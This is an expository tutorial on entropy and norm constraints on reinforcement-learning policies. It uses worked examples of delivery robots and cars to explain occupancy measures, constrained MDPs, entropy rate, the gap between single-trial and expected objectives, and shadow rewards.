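# Entropy and variance constraints on learned policies: keeping agents exploratory or predictable

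## Policies, occupancy measures and constraints

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward after each action. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase its total reward. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Ordinary training does not restrict these probabilities, so the policy can become so fixed that the agent never tries anything new, or so random that people nearby cannot predict its next action. Entropy and variance constraints are conditions added to training to guard against one outcome or the other.

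*Scalable Primal-Dual Actor-Critic Method for Safe Multi-Agent RL with General Utilities* (Ying, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents two such conditions. The entropy floor is a lower limit on how evenly an agent spreads its visits over states, which keeps it exploring. The norm floor is a lower limit on the squared ℓ2 norm (the sum of squares) of the agent's action frequencies, which keeps it from acting too randomly. Both conditions depend on how often the agent visits states or takes actions, so the mathematics starts with counting visits.

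### A robot with two corridors

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution $\rho$ over states, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$ for the next state $s'$. "Markov" means that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

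For example, suppose a hospital delivery robot has three states: the depot, the left corridor and the right corridor. At the depot it can go left or right. In a corridor its only action is "go on", which completes the delivery and returns it to the depot one step later. Going left earns a reward of 1, going right earns 0.8 because that corridor is slower, and "go on" earns 0.

A policy $\pi(a|s)$ for this robot has one parameter, the probability $x$ of going left. The policy is deterministic if $x$ is 0 or 1 and stochastic in between. The return is the sum of rewards over a run, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The robot leaves the depot at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on. With $\gamma = 0.9$, those steps have weights 1, 0.81, 0.656..., which sum to about 5.26. The expected return is therefore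 $5.26\,(0.8 + 0.2x)$, which ranges from 4.21 if the robot always goes right to 5.26 if it always goes left.

In general, the return need not be a concave function of the policy, so the usual guarantees of convex optimisation do not apply. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) works through a case with two decision points, where the return contains the product of the two action probabilities. A change of variable removes the problem.

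### Counting visits

The new variable is the state-action occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later steps discounted:

$$d_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \,\Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a).$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the entries sum to 1. Ying and colleagues leave it out, so their measure sums to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which would be 10 here. This changes the scale of a threshold on a norm, but nothing of substance. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025) describes the measure as the result of averaging out time with a geometric distribution. If a run halts with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step, $d_\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in $s$ taking $a$ when it halts.

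| State and action | Occupancy | Always left ($x=1$) | Even split ($x=0.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| depot, left | $x/(1+\gamma)$ | 0.526 | 0.263 |
| depot, right | $(1-x)/(1+\gamma)$ | 0 | 0.263 |
| left corridor, go on | $\gamma x/(1+\gamma)$ | 0.474 | 0.237 |
| right corridor, go on | $\gamma(1-x)/(1+\gamma)$ | 0 | 0.237 |

Summing the occupancy measure over actions gives the state marginal, the share of time the agent spends in each state, and summing it over states gives the action marginal, the share of time spent on each action. The entropy floor applies to the state marginal and the norm floor to the action marginal.

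Not every table of non-negative numbers is the occupancy measure of some policy. The robot cannot spend time in a corridor without first leaving the depot. The flow equations express this bookkeeping, one for each state $s'$:

$$\sum_a d(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\rho(s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a}P(s'|s,a)\,d(s,a).$$

The left side is the time spent in $s'$. The right side is the inflow from runs that start there plus runs that arrive there. For the left corridor, the equation is $0.474x = 0 + 0.9 \times 0.526x$, which holds.

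These equations are linear in $d$. Together with the condition that no entry is negative, they define a polytope, a convex body with flat faces. Any weighted average of two achievable measures is therefore achievable too. The robot's polytope is a line segment with "always left" at one end and "always right" at the other. In general, as Grand-Clément notes, the corners of the polytope are the measures of deterministic policies.

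Dividing an occupancy measure by its sum over actions recovers the policy, $\pi(a|s) = d(s,a)/\sum_b d(s,b)$. In a state that is never visited, the denominator is zero and any action probabilities can be used. For the even split, the formula gives $0.263/0.526 = 1/2$.

The occupancy measure loses some information about a policy. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) includes the classical result that every policy with memory has the same occupancy measure as some policy without it. Suppose one robot tosses a coin before each trip to choose between two corridors, and another tosses a coin once in the morning and uses the same corridor all day. Their occupancy measures are identical, but after watching one trip, an onlooker can predict the second robot's corridor for the rest of the day and can't predict the first robot's next one.

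*Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (Santos, Vital and colleagues, 2026) gives a related example about exploration. A robot has three rooms to cover, but it may break down permanently in the passage to the third. Under a policy that attempts the passage, the robot covers all three rooms in some runs and breaks down in others. The occupancy measure averages over all of these runs, so it may not resemble any single one.

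With several agents, the full measure covers every combination of everyone's states and actions, and it grows exponentially with their number. Ying and colleagues therefore work with the local occupancy measure, which counts only agent $i$'s own states and actions:

$$d_{\pi,i}(s_i,a_i) = \sum_{s_{-i},\,a_{-i}} d_\pi(s,a),$$

where $s_{-i}$ and $a_{-i}$ are the states and actions of all the others. Two hospital robots have nine joint states, but each robot's local measure still has the four rows of the table above. Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Convex Markov Games and Beyond*, use a variant for agents that share one state, summing over the other agents' actions alone. They point out that each agent can estimate such a marginal independently, which it cannot do with the joint measure. The agents remain coupled all the same. If the second robot tends to block the left corridor,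 the first robot's local measure changes although its policy has not.

### Too rigid, too random

The expected reward at step $t$ is the sum over all pairs of $\Pr(s_t=s, a_t=a)\,r(s,a)$. Discounting and adding up over $t$ gives

$$\text{expected return} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

So the return is linear in the occupancy measure, though generally not in the policy. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, and possibly at other points if there are ties. The corners here correspond to deterministic policies, so some optimal policy is always deterministic.

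"Always left" would still be the only optimum if its advantage were much smaller, for example if the right corridor earned 0.999 instead of 0.8. A robot with that policy shows the first failure, rigidity. It collects no data on the right corridor, so it can't learn from experience if that corridor later becomes the faster one.

A common remedy is an action-entropy bonus. At each step the agent receives, on top of the reward, $\alpha$ times the entropy $-\sum_a \pi(a|s)\log\pi(a|s)$, which is zero for a certain action and largest for a uniform choice. At the depot the robot then maximises

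$$0.8 + 0.2x + \alpha\,[-x\log x - (1-x)\log(1-x)],$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $x/(1-x) = e^{0.2/\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the robot goes left 88% of the time and its return falls from 5.26 to 5.14. With $\alpha = 1$ it goes left 55% of the time, for a return of 4.79, and anyone waiting in a corridor might as well toss a coin. No positive $\alpha$ brings back a deterministic policy, because the slope of the entropy is infinite at both ends of the segment. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, give the general version: the bonus is a strictly concave function of the occupancy measure. Adding it bends the flat objective, and the optimum moves off the corner towards the middle.

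That is the second failure, and the bonus can cause it without adding any exploration. If the depot had two doors into the same corridor, the bonus would reward the robot for choosing between them at random, even though this would never take it anywhere new.

### Constraints and their prices

The weight $\alpha$ has another drawback. It has no meaning of its own, and a designer has to train the agent to find out how much randomness a given weight produces. A constraint sets the quantity directly. In a constrained Markov decision process the agent maximises its expected return subject to limits on other discounted sums, for instance

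$$\max_{d}\ \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d(s,a) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a}u(s,a)\,d(s,a)\ \ge\ b,$$

where $d$ must satisfy the flow equations and $u$ is a second reward, such as minus the noise or the energy that an action costs.

Suppose the left corridor runs past patients' rooms, and the hospital allows at most 60% of trips (discounted) to go that way. The best policy is now $x = 0.6$, the interior point where the constraint cuts the segment. Constraints can thus make randomness necessary even when the objective doesn't reward it.

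The usual tool is a Lagrange multiplier $\mu \ge 0$, which sets the penalty for breaking the constraint. For a fixed $\mu$ the problem is ordinary reinforcement learning with a combined reward, as *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out. Here going left would earn $1-\mu$ and going right 0.8. Training once on the combined reward generally fails, even with the correct $\mu$. The robot always goes left when $\mu < 0.2$, which breaks the limit, and always goes right when $\mu > 0.2$, which gives up reward that the limit would have allowed. At exactly $\mu = 0.2$ the two corridors earn the same and every $x$ is optimal, so a standard algorithm may well return one of the two ends.

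*ReLOAD* (2023) calls this the scalarization fallacy and notes an exception for thresholds near the extreme of what is achievable, where one reward dominates. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives a small example in which the optimal policy takes an action with probability 2/3. Training on one fixed combined reward can miss this policy in the same way.

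Restricting the search to deterministic policies does not fix the method. The only deterministic policy within the hospital's limit is "always right", with a return of 4.21, against 4.84 for the 60/40 mixture. At the correct multiplier, the Lagrangian's value equals the mixture's, so it overstates what a deterministic policy can reach. *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation* (2025) relies on the general result that the Lagrangian and constrained problems have equal values when stochastic policies are allowed, though the values can differ when they are not.

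### Beyond linear constraints

Entropy and norm floors do not fit this framework, because entropy and the squared norm are nonlinear in the occupancy measure. The wider formulation replaces both sums with general functions:

$$\max_\pi\ f(d_\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g(d_\pi)\ge 0.$$

A constrained Markov decision process is the special case in which $f$ and $g$ are linear (up to a constant). Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, extended the linear constraints to convex ones, and their examples include an entropy constraint on state visits. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020), in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, studied the problem with concave $f$ and no constraints.

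On the robot's segment, $x$ also fixes how the robot divides its time between the corridors, so an entropy floor keeps $x$ in a band around one half. A norm floor removes the middle of the segment and leaves two separate pieces, near "always left" and near "always right". No set of linear constraints can reproduce this, because linear constraints always leave a convex region. The norm floor is therefore harder to optimise over than the entropy floor, even though its formula is simpler.

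Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) proved in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* that for some convex objectives, no fixed reward has exactly the same set of optimal policies. Every fixed reward has at least one deterministic optimal policy, but some objectives, such as maximum entropy, have none. For example, if the robot should divide its visits evenly between the corridors, a fixed reward must be the same for both, and then always going left is just as good as the even split.

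General utilities also require more computation. Most reinforcement learning algorithms use the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a state into the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Zhang and colleagues point out that this equation fails for general utilities. When the objective is an even spread of visits, the value of entering the left corridor depends on how often the policy enters it at other times, so a visit has no fixed value. Training therefore has to recompute the reward as the policy changes.

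### Who bears the cost

A rigid agent mostly harms the people who rely on it to notice change. If the left corridor closes for repairs, the wards at the far end wait for their deliveries while the robot keeps turning left, and the staff who run it have no record of how the other route performs. Too much randomness harms those who share the space, such as a porter with a bed who needs to know which corridor will be clear, or a second robot whose best route depends on the first. Ying and colleagues give autonomous driving and collaboration between people and AI as applications where other agents need a policy to be predictable. Random decisions are also hard to justify to the people who must carry them out. In Grand-Clément's medical example, the states are patients' conditions and the actions are treatments. A stochastic policy can assign different treatments to two patients in the same condition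 because of a random draw, and a doctor would have to explain that to both of them.

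## What entropy, the ℓ2 norm and variance measure

An entropy floor and a norm floor each set a minimum for a single number computed from a list of probabilities. Their effect depends on the formula, but even more on which probabilities go into it. For example, a robot can divide its visits evenly among all the rooms even though its next move is always completely predictable.

### Three formulas

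Let $p = (p_1,\dots,p_n)$ be probabilities that sum to 1, such as the shares of time an agent spends on each of $n$ actions. Their Shannon entropy is

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i,$$

where $0\log 0$ counts as 0. The quantity $-\log p_i$ is the surprise of outcome $i$, which is zero for a certain outcome and large for a rare one, so entropy is the average surprise. It ranges from 0, when one outcome is certain, to $\log n$, when all are equally likely. Logarithms here are natural. Some papers use base 2, which gives the answer in bits (1 bit is 0.693 in natural units).

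The squared ℓ2 norm is $\|p\|^2 = \sum_i p_i^2$, the probability that two independent draws from $p$ give the same outcome. Unlike entropy, it is smallest for a uniform distribution, where it equals $1/n$ for $n$ outcomes, and largest for a deterministic one, where it equals 1. It is at most the largest $p_i$, so requiring a squared norm of at least 0.6 guarantees that the agent spends at least 60% of its time on a single action.

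The variance of the entries treats the $n$ probabilities as ordinary numbers and measures how far they lie from their mean, which is always $1/n$. Expanding the square gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(p) = \frac1n\sum_i\Big(p_i-\frac1n\Big)^2 = \frac1n\Big(\|p\|^2-\frac1n\Big), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \|p\|^2 = \frac1n + n\,\mathrm{Var}(p).$$

When the number of actions is fixed, a lower bound on the ℓ2 norm is also a lower bound on the variance of the action probabilities. Higher variance here means the probabilities are more unequal, which makes the agent easier to predict, even though variance usually indicates randomness.

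Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026) use the same expansion for the opposite purpose in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*. They minimise the squared norm of an agent's state distribution to spread its visits over states. By the expansion, this is the same as minimising the squared distance from the uniform distribution.

The squared norm also determines an entropy. Taricco (2026), in *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the formula for the Rényi entropies, a family with one parameter $\alpha$:

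$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_i p_i^\alpha.$$

As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the Rényi entropy of order $\alpha$ becomes Shannon entropy, and at $\alpha = 2$ it equals $-\log\|p\|^2$. A floor of $c$ on $\|p\|^2$ therefore limits the Rényi entropy of order 2 to at most $-\log c$.

| Distribution over five actions | Shannon entropy | Squared norm | Variance of entries | Rényi entropy, order 2 |
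|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.609 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.609 |
| 50% on each of two | 0.693 | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.693 |
| 80% on one, 5% on each of the others | 0.778 | 0.65 | 0.09 | 0.431 |
| 100% on one | 0 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0 |

Shannon entropy and the squared norm rank the two middle rows differently. The 50/50 agent is more predictable than the agent that takes one action 80% of the time if we measure by Shannon entropy, but less predictable if we measure by the squared norm. This happens because Shannon entropy gives more weight to rare actions. Each 5% action adds 0.15 to the Shannon entropy but only 0.0025 to the squared norm.

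The difference grows with the number of actions. If an agent takes one action 80% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over 1,000 others, its squared norm is still 0.64, but its Shannon entropy is 1.88, more than that of a uniform choice among six actions. So under a fixed lower limit on the norm, Shannon entropy can grow without bound as the number of actions increases. An upper limit of $h$ on Shannon entropy, however, guarantees a squared norm of at least $e^{-h}$, because the Rényi entropy of order 2 never exceeds Shannon entropy.

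Papers differ in how they scale and define these quantities. Ying and colleagues normalise the distribution in their entropy floor, but they apply the norm floor to an unnormalised measure. This multiplies the squared norm by $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ and five actions it ranges from 20 to 100 instead of 0.2 to 1. "Variance" also has several meanings. *Enhancing Diversity In Parallel Agents* (De Paola, Zamboni and colleagues, 2025) uses it for $\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = 1-\|p\|^2$, which rises as the distribution spreads out, whereas the variance of the entries falls. The variance of a numerical action, such as a steering angle, and the variance of the return are different quantities again.

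### Which probabilities go in

These formulas apply to any probability distribution, and a policy produces at least four distributions of interest. Taricco reviews several of them and concludes that their entropies are mathematically related but "not interchangeable".

| Distribution | Formula | High entropy means that |
|---|---|---|
| Actions in a given state | $\pi(a \mid s)$ | an onlooker who sees the state can't tell what the agent will do |
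| Action marginal | $\sum_s d_\pi(s,a)$ | the agent divides its time among many actions |
| Visited states | $\sum_a d_\pi(s,a)$ | the agent divides its time among many states |
| Next state, given the present one | $P_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,P(s' \mid s,a)$ | an onlooker who sees where the agent is can't tell where it will be next |

The action-entropy bonus uses the first row. As Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2026) point out in *Maximum-Entropy Exploration with Future State-Action Visitation Measures*, this bonus rewards random actions regardless of the states they lead to. With the two doors into one corridor, for instance, the action is random but the next state is certain. Conversely, on a slippery floor, the robot's next state can be unpredictable even if it always chooses the same action.

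### The entropy rate

The last row gives a separate distribution for every state. To describe the agent's behaviour as a whole, one needs an average over states, and the entropy rate provides it. Let $X_0, X_1, X_2, \dots$ be the states the agent passes through. The joint entropy of the first steps splits into a sum,

$$H(X_0,\dots,X_T) = H(X_0) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} H(X_t \mid X_0,\dots,X_{t-1}),$$

where each term on the right is a conditional entropy, the uncertainty that remains about the next state after one has seen all the earlier ones. The entropy rate is the limit of this total divided by $T$, so it is the average uncertainty per step.

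If the policy has no memory, only the present state matters for the next one. Each conditional entropy is then an average of the transition entropies

$$\ell(s) = -\sum_{s'}P_\pi(s' \mid s)\log P_\pi(s' \mid s),$$

and the entropy rate becomes $\sum_s \mu(s)\,\ell(s)$, where $\mu(s)$ is the long-run share of time in state $s$. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023) derive this formula in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* and use it to train agents whose movements are easy to forecast.

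The hospital robot from the previous section spends half its steps at the depot. If it goes left or right with equal probability, the depot's transition entropy is 0.693. The corridors have zero transition entropy because the robot always returns from them to the depot. The entropy rate is therefore $0.5 \times 0.693 = 0.347$ per step. The rate is 0.18 if the robot goes left 88% of the time, and zero if it always goes left.

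Omitting the division by $T$ gives the total entropy of the path, which equals the sum over states of $\ell(s)$ times the expected number of visits to $s$. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Savas, Ornik and colleagues, 2018) uses this total. It is useful for a task that ends, but it is infinite for an agent that keeps making random choices at a steady rate. The entropy rate stays finite in both cases.

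The formula with $\mu$ and $\ell$ fails for policies with memory. Suppose the robot alternates between going left and right at the depot. It goes left half the time, so the formula gives 0.347. But each trip determines the next, so the true entropy rate is zero.

The term "local entropy" has two meanings in this literature. Savas et al. and Jarne Ornia et al. use it for $\ell(s)$, the uncertainty about the next move from state $s$. Ying et al. use it for the entropy of the states that one agent in a group visits. Jarne Ornia et al. try to make their local entropy small on average, while Ying et al. require theirs to be large.

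### A patrol through every room

Suppose a security robot cycles through ten rooms in a fixed order, spending one step in each. In the long run it spends a tenth of its time in each room, so its state-occupancy entropy is $\log 10 = 2.303$, the highest possible value for ten rooms. (With discounting at $\gamma = 0.9$, the first rooms count for more and the entropy is 2.26.) Its entropy rate is zero, because each room determines the next.

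| Long-run behaviour in ten rooms | State-occupancy entropy | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed round of all ten rooms | 2.303 | 0 |
| A random room out of ten at each step | 2.303 | 2.303 |
| A random room out of two at each step | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Always the same room | 0 | 0 |

Jarne Ornia and colleagues give a two-state example. An agent moves back and forth between A and B, with a tiny probability of staying in A for another step. It spends about half its time in each state, but its path is almost completely predictable.

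An entropy floor on visited states does not force an agent to be unpredictable. The patrol robot meets the strictest possible floor, yet its schedule is predictable. An upper limit on state-occupancy entropy would make the agent predictable, since the entropy rate never exceeds the entropy of the long-run state distribution, but it would also confine the robot to a few rooms. Jarne Ornia and colleagues draw this contrast with Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning, a 2021 method that discourages patrolling because it penalises an agent for entering states it rarely visits.

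State entropy can also be measured at a single moment instead of over a whole run. Akshay, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Objectives in Markov Decision Processes*, study the distribution over states at each time step. One of their motivating examples is a drug in the body, where doctors can measure the concentration in each tissue but can't follow single molecules. For the patrol robot, this entropy is zero at every step if the starting room is known. If all ten rooms are equally likely starting points, it is 2.303 at every step, even though seeing the robot once would be enough to predict all its later positions.

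Akshay and colleagues prove that keeping this entropy low is NP-hard, even approximately, so probably no efficient general method exists. They also found that random actions can help keep it low, which means that more randomness in the actions can lead to less randomness in the resulting states. In an example with four states, choosing one action with probability 0.7 keeps the entropy within a limit of 1.092 at every step, but neither deterministic strategy does.

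### Braking at red, driving at green

A car that always brakes at a red light and drives at a green one is perfectly predictable to anyone who can see the light. But if the light is red half the time, whatever the car does, the car's action marginal is 50% braking and 50% driving. This marginal has an entropy of 0.693 and a squared norm of 0.5, the lowest possible for two actions.

The entropy of the action marginal is the sum of two parts:

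$$H(A) = H(A \mid S) + I(S;A).$$

The conditional entropy $H(A \mid S)$ is the uncertainty about the action that remains once you know the state. The mutual information $I(S;A)$ measures how strongly the action depends on the state. For this car, all the entropy comes from the mutual information. A constraint on the marginal doesn't distinguish this responsiveness from randomness.

The car would not meet a norm floor of 0.6. To meet it, the car would have to choose one of its actions at least 72% of the time, for example by driving through 45% of red lights or braking at 45% of green lights. Either change would make the car less predictable to the people at the crossing, and driving through red lights would also kill some of them. A car that always drove, whatever the lights showed, would meet any norm floor.

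The marginal can also hide randomness. Suppose another car drives straight on 95% of the time and turns left or right with equal probability at the remaining junctions. Its action marginal has a squared norm of 0.90, but a cyclist waiting at one of those junctions can't predict which way it will turn.

Ying and colleagues intend a floor on the action marginal to help other agents predict a policy. Whether it does depends on what those agents can see. The marginal is the right distribution for an onlooker who can't see the state, such as a pedestrian who hears the car but can't see the traffic light. For better-informed onlookers, the distribution of actions in each state is more relevant.

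The environment also limits how high a norm floor can be. The hospital robot must take the action "go on" after every trip into a corridor, so even under the policy "always left" it divides its time almost evenly between two actions. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this policy's squared norm is 0.501, the highest value any policy for this robot can reach.

### One coin toss, then the same route forever

In the last case, a robot tosses a fair coin when it starts, goes to the east or west wing depending on the result, and stays there. Averaged over many runs, it spends half its time in each wing, so the expected distribution has entropy 0.693 and squared norm 0.5. In any single run, the robot spends all its time in one wing, so the distribution has entropy 0 and squared norm 1.

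The occupancy measure is an expected distribution, so both kinds of floor apply to the 50/50 split. The robot meets an entropy floor of 0.6, even though every single run falls far below it. It fails a norm floor of 0.8 that every single run would pass. Both errors follow from Jensen's inequality. Entropy is concave, so the entropy of an average distribution is at least as high as the average of the entropies. The squared norm is convex, so the squared norm of an average distribution is at most the average of the squared norms. An entropy floor on the expected distribution is therefore too lenient about single runs. A norm floor is stricter than it needs to be on average, but some individual runs can still fall short of it.

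Maximising the entropy of the expected distribution can even produce this kind of robot. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) describes an environment with three states in which one action at the start reveals an unknown fact about how the environment works. Every policy that maximises the state-visitation entropy never takes this action, and instead picks one of the uninformative states at random and stays there.

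De Paola and colleagues give a formula that shows where the missing variety went. They study $m$ agents that collect data in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment. If agent $i$ has state distribution $d_i$ and $\bar d$ is the average of these distributions, then

$$H(\bar d) = \frac1m\sum_i H(d_i) + \frac1m\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d_i\,\|\,\bar d).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far each agent's distribution is from the average. If the agents visit regions that don't overlap, the second term is $\log m$, however narrow each agent's own region is. The same formula holds with runs in place of agents. For the coin-tossing robot, the variety within runs is zero, and all of the 0.693 comes from differences between runs.

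The expected distribution is often a sensible target for parallel data collection, as with a fleet of simulators, because the data go into a common pool and it makes no difference which agent visited which state. De Paola and colleagues argue that specialised agents are even preferable, because it takes fewer samples to estimate a low-entropy distribution accurately. The expected distribution is a poor target for a single robot that has to check both wings in one night.

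Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, examine this gap in general. Convex reinforcement learning covers objectives that are convex or concave functions of the state distribution, such as entropy. The usual formulation scores the expected distribution, $f(\mathbb E[\hat d\,])$, where $\hat d$ is the distribution in one run. This assumes infinitely many runs, or "trials". In practice an agent has a finite number of trials, and its score is $\mathbb E[f(\hat d\,)]$, with $\hat d$ now averaged over those trials. The two scores are equal for ordinary rewards and linear constraints, but they differ for entropy. Mutti and colleagues prove that the loss from optimising the infinite-trial score instead of the finite-trial one shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$ with the number of trials $n$. This bound guarantees little for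 a robot that trains in simulation and then has one run in the real world.

They also measured the effect in a small environment with three states and six-step runs. The policy best for single runs visited the three states equally often in every run, while the policy best for the expected distribution acted at random in all three states and visited them unevenly in some runs.

The better policy needed memory. Memory does not help maximise the entropy of the expected distribution, but within a single run an agent has to know where it has been to choose where to go next. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) proves that a deterministic policy with memory is always sufficient to maximise the expected entropy of a single run, while policies without memory generally fall short. This kind of thorough exploration therefore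 needs no random actions. The hospital robot that alternates between corridors covers both in every run, and a porter who remembers its last trip can predict the next. However, finding the best such policy is NP-hard.

It might seem that a long enough run would make the problem disappear, and Mutti and colleagues suggested as much. Santos, Sardinha and Melo (2024), in *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, show that this is only partly true. Their counterexample is close to the coin-tossing robot: an agent leaves its starting state by one random choice and then stays in one of two states forever. For the squared norm, the gap over $K$ trials is exactly

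$$\mathbb E\,\|\hat d_K\|^2 - \|\mathbb E\,\hat d\,\|^2 = \frac1K\sum_s \mathrm{Var}\big[\hat d(s)\big],$$

where the variance is now across runs. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a fair choice, the squared norm of the expected distribution is 0.415, and in every single run it is 0.82. Pooling ten runs brings the average down to 0.456.

Santos and colleagues prove that the gap vanishes for long-run averages if every policy leads to a single set of states that the agent keeps revisiting, because all sufficiently long runs then visit states in nearly the same proportions. In theory, a small probability of switching wings would therefore close the gap for the coin-tossing robot, but if it switched once a year, a night's patrol would still cover only one wing. With discounting, the gap generally remains even in infinitely long runs because early steps carry more weight.

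Letting the agent keep a tally of its visits can improve single runs. *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (Santos, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) adds the tally to the state, which turns the task back into ordinary reinforcement learning on a much larger set of states. Before each action, the agent simulates possible continuations and scores the tallies they would produce. This method outperformed the baselines in experiments with discrete states and actions.

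Bolland and colleagues change the reward instead. At each step, their agent receives a bonus for the entropy of the states and actions it is likely to visit from then on. A robot that has settled in one wing would receive little of this bonus, however varied its runs are on average. In their experiments, agents explored more within single runs and slightly less across runs. Most of the methods they compared performed similarly on ordinary tasks.

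Both approaches improve the average run, but neither guarantees that every run meets a threshold. A sample-path constraint requires each run to meet the threshold with probability one. Santos and colleagues trace such constraints to work by Ross and Varadarajan in the late 1980s, which limited each run's average cost rather than its entropy.

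## Training a policy under a nonlinear constraint

Entropy and the squared norm each describe a policy's behaviour as a whole, but reinforcement learning algorithms need a reward at every step. Differentiating the constraint gives such a reward, called the shadow reward. It measures how much one more visit to a state, or one more use of an action, would raise the entropy or the norm.

### The shadow reward

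Suppose the policy $\pi_\theta$ has adjustable parameters $\theta$, such as the weights of a neural network. Ying and colleagues work with the unnormalised occupancy measure $\lambda = d/(1-\gamma)$, for which the expected return is simply $\sum r(s,a)\,\lambda(s,a)$. When the parameters change, this return changes at the rate

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\lambda(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\lambda(s,a).$$

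For any differentiable function $g$ of the occupancy measure, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta\, g(\lambda) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\partial g}{\partial\lambda(s,a)}\,\nabla_\theta\lambda(s,a).$$

The two right-hand sides match if $r = \partial g/\partial\lambda$, so the constraint has the same gradient as an ordinary return whose reward is $\partial g/\partial\lambda$. Standard algorithms estimate such gradients from sample runs and make an action more likely when high rewards tend to follow it.

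An entropy floor has $g(\lambda) = -\sum_s d(s)\log d(s) - c$, where $d(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_a\lambda(s,a)$ is the share of time in state $s$. Its shadow reward is

$$r_g(s,a) = -(1-\gamma)\,(\log d(s) + 1).$$

The "+1" changes the reward of every step by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The logarithm makes the reward higher in rarer states. If the hospital robot goes left on 88% of its trips and $\gamma = 0.9$, the reward for a step in the right corridor is 0.2 higher than for a step in the left one. At 99% the difference is 0.46, and at an even split it is zero.

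For a norm floor, $g(\lambda) = \sum_a\big(\sum_s\lambda(s,a)\big)^2 - c$, and the derivative is

$$r_g(s,a) = 2\sum_{s'}\lambda(s',a) = \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\,w(a),$$

where $w(a)$ is the share of time the agent currently spends on action $a$. This pays for habits. When the robot goes left 88% of the time, the shadow reward is 9.3 for going left and 1.3 for going right. Training then makes "left" more frequent, which raises its shadow reward further. With an entropy floor the feedback runs the other way, because a state's shadow reward falls as visits to it increase.

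At an exactly even split, the norm is at its lowest, but the norm floor's shadow reward is the same for both directions, so the gradient doesn't favour either habit. A small imbalance in the initial policy, or noise in the first few batches of data, decides which one forms.

A shadow reward is only valid near the current policy. For the robot that goes left 88% of the time, the policy that maximises the entropy floor's shadow reward alone always goes right, which is even more lopsided. Training therefore has to take small steps and recompute the reward after each one. Milosevic and Scherf point out that proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm, already does something similar by improving a linear approximation around the current policy and penalising large changes. They argue that algorithms of this kind should handle nonlinear objectives about as well as ordinary ones.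 Q-learning, which estimates the value of optimal behaviour directly, doesn't work without modification, because the equation it solves describes the best policy for the current shadow reward, which is generally not the best policy for the nonlinear problem.

### Two rooms and an entropy floor

A small case can be solved by hand. A robot chooses between two rooms at each step (including the first) and earns 1 for every step in room 1 and nothing in room 2. If $q$ is the share of time in room 1, its average reward per step is $q$ and its state-occupancy entropy is $H(q) = -q\log q-(1-q)\log(1-q)$. Without a constraint, it stays in room 1 forever. With an entropy floor $c$, the Lagrangian is

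$$q + \mu\,(H(q)-c),$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\mu = \frac{1}{\log\frac{q}{1-q}}.$$

The best policy spends as much time in room 1 as the entropy floor allows, so $H(q) = c$ determines $q$, and $q$ determines the multiplier.

| Entropy floor (nats) | Time in room 1 | Multiplier $\mu$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 71% | 1.10 |
| 0.693 (the maximum) | 50% | unbounded |

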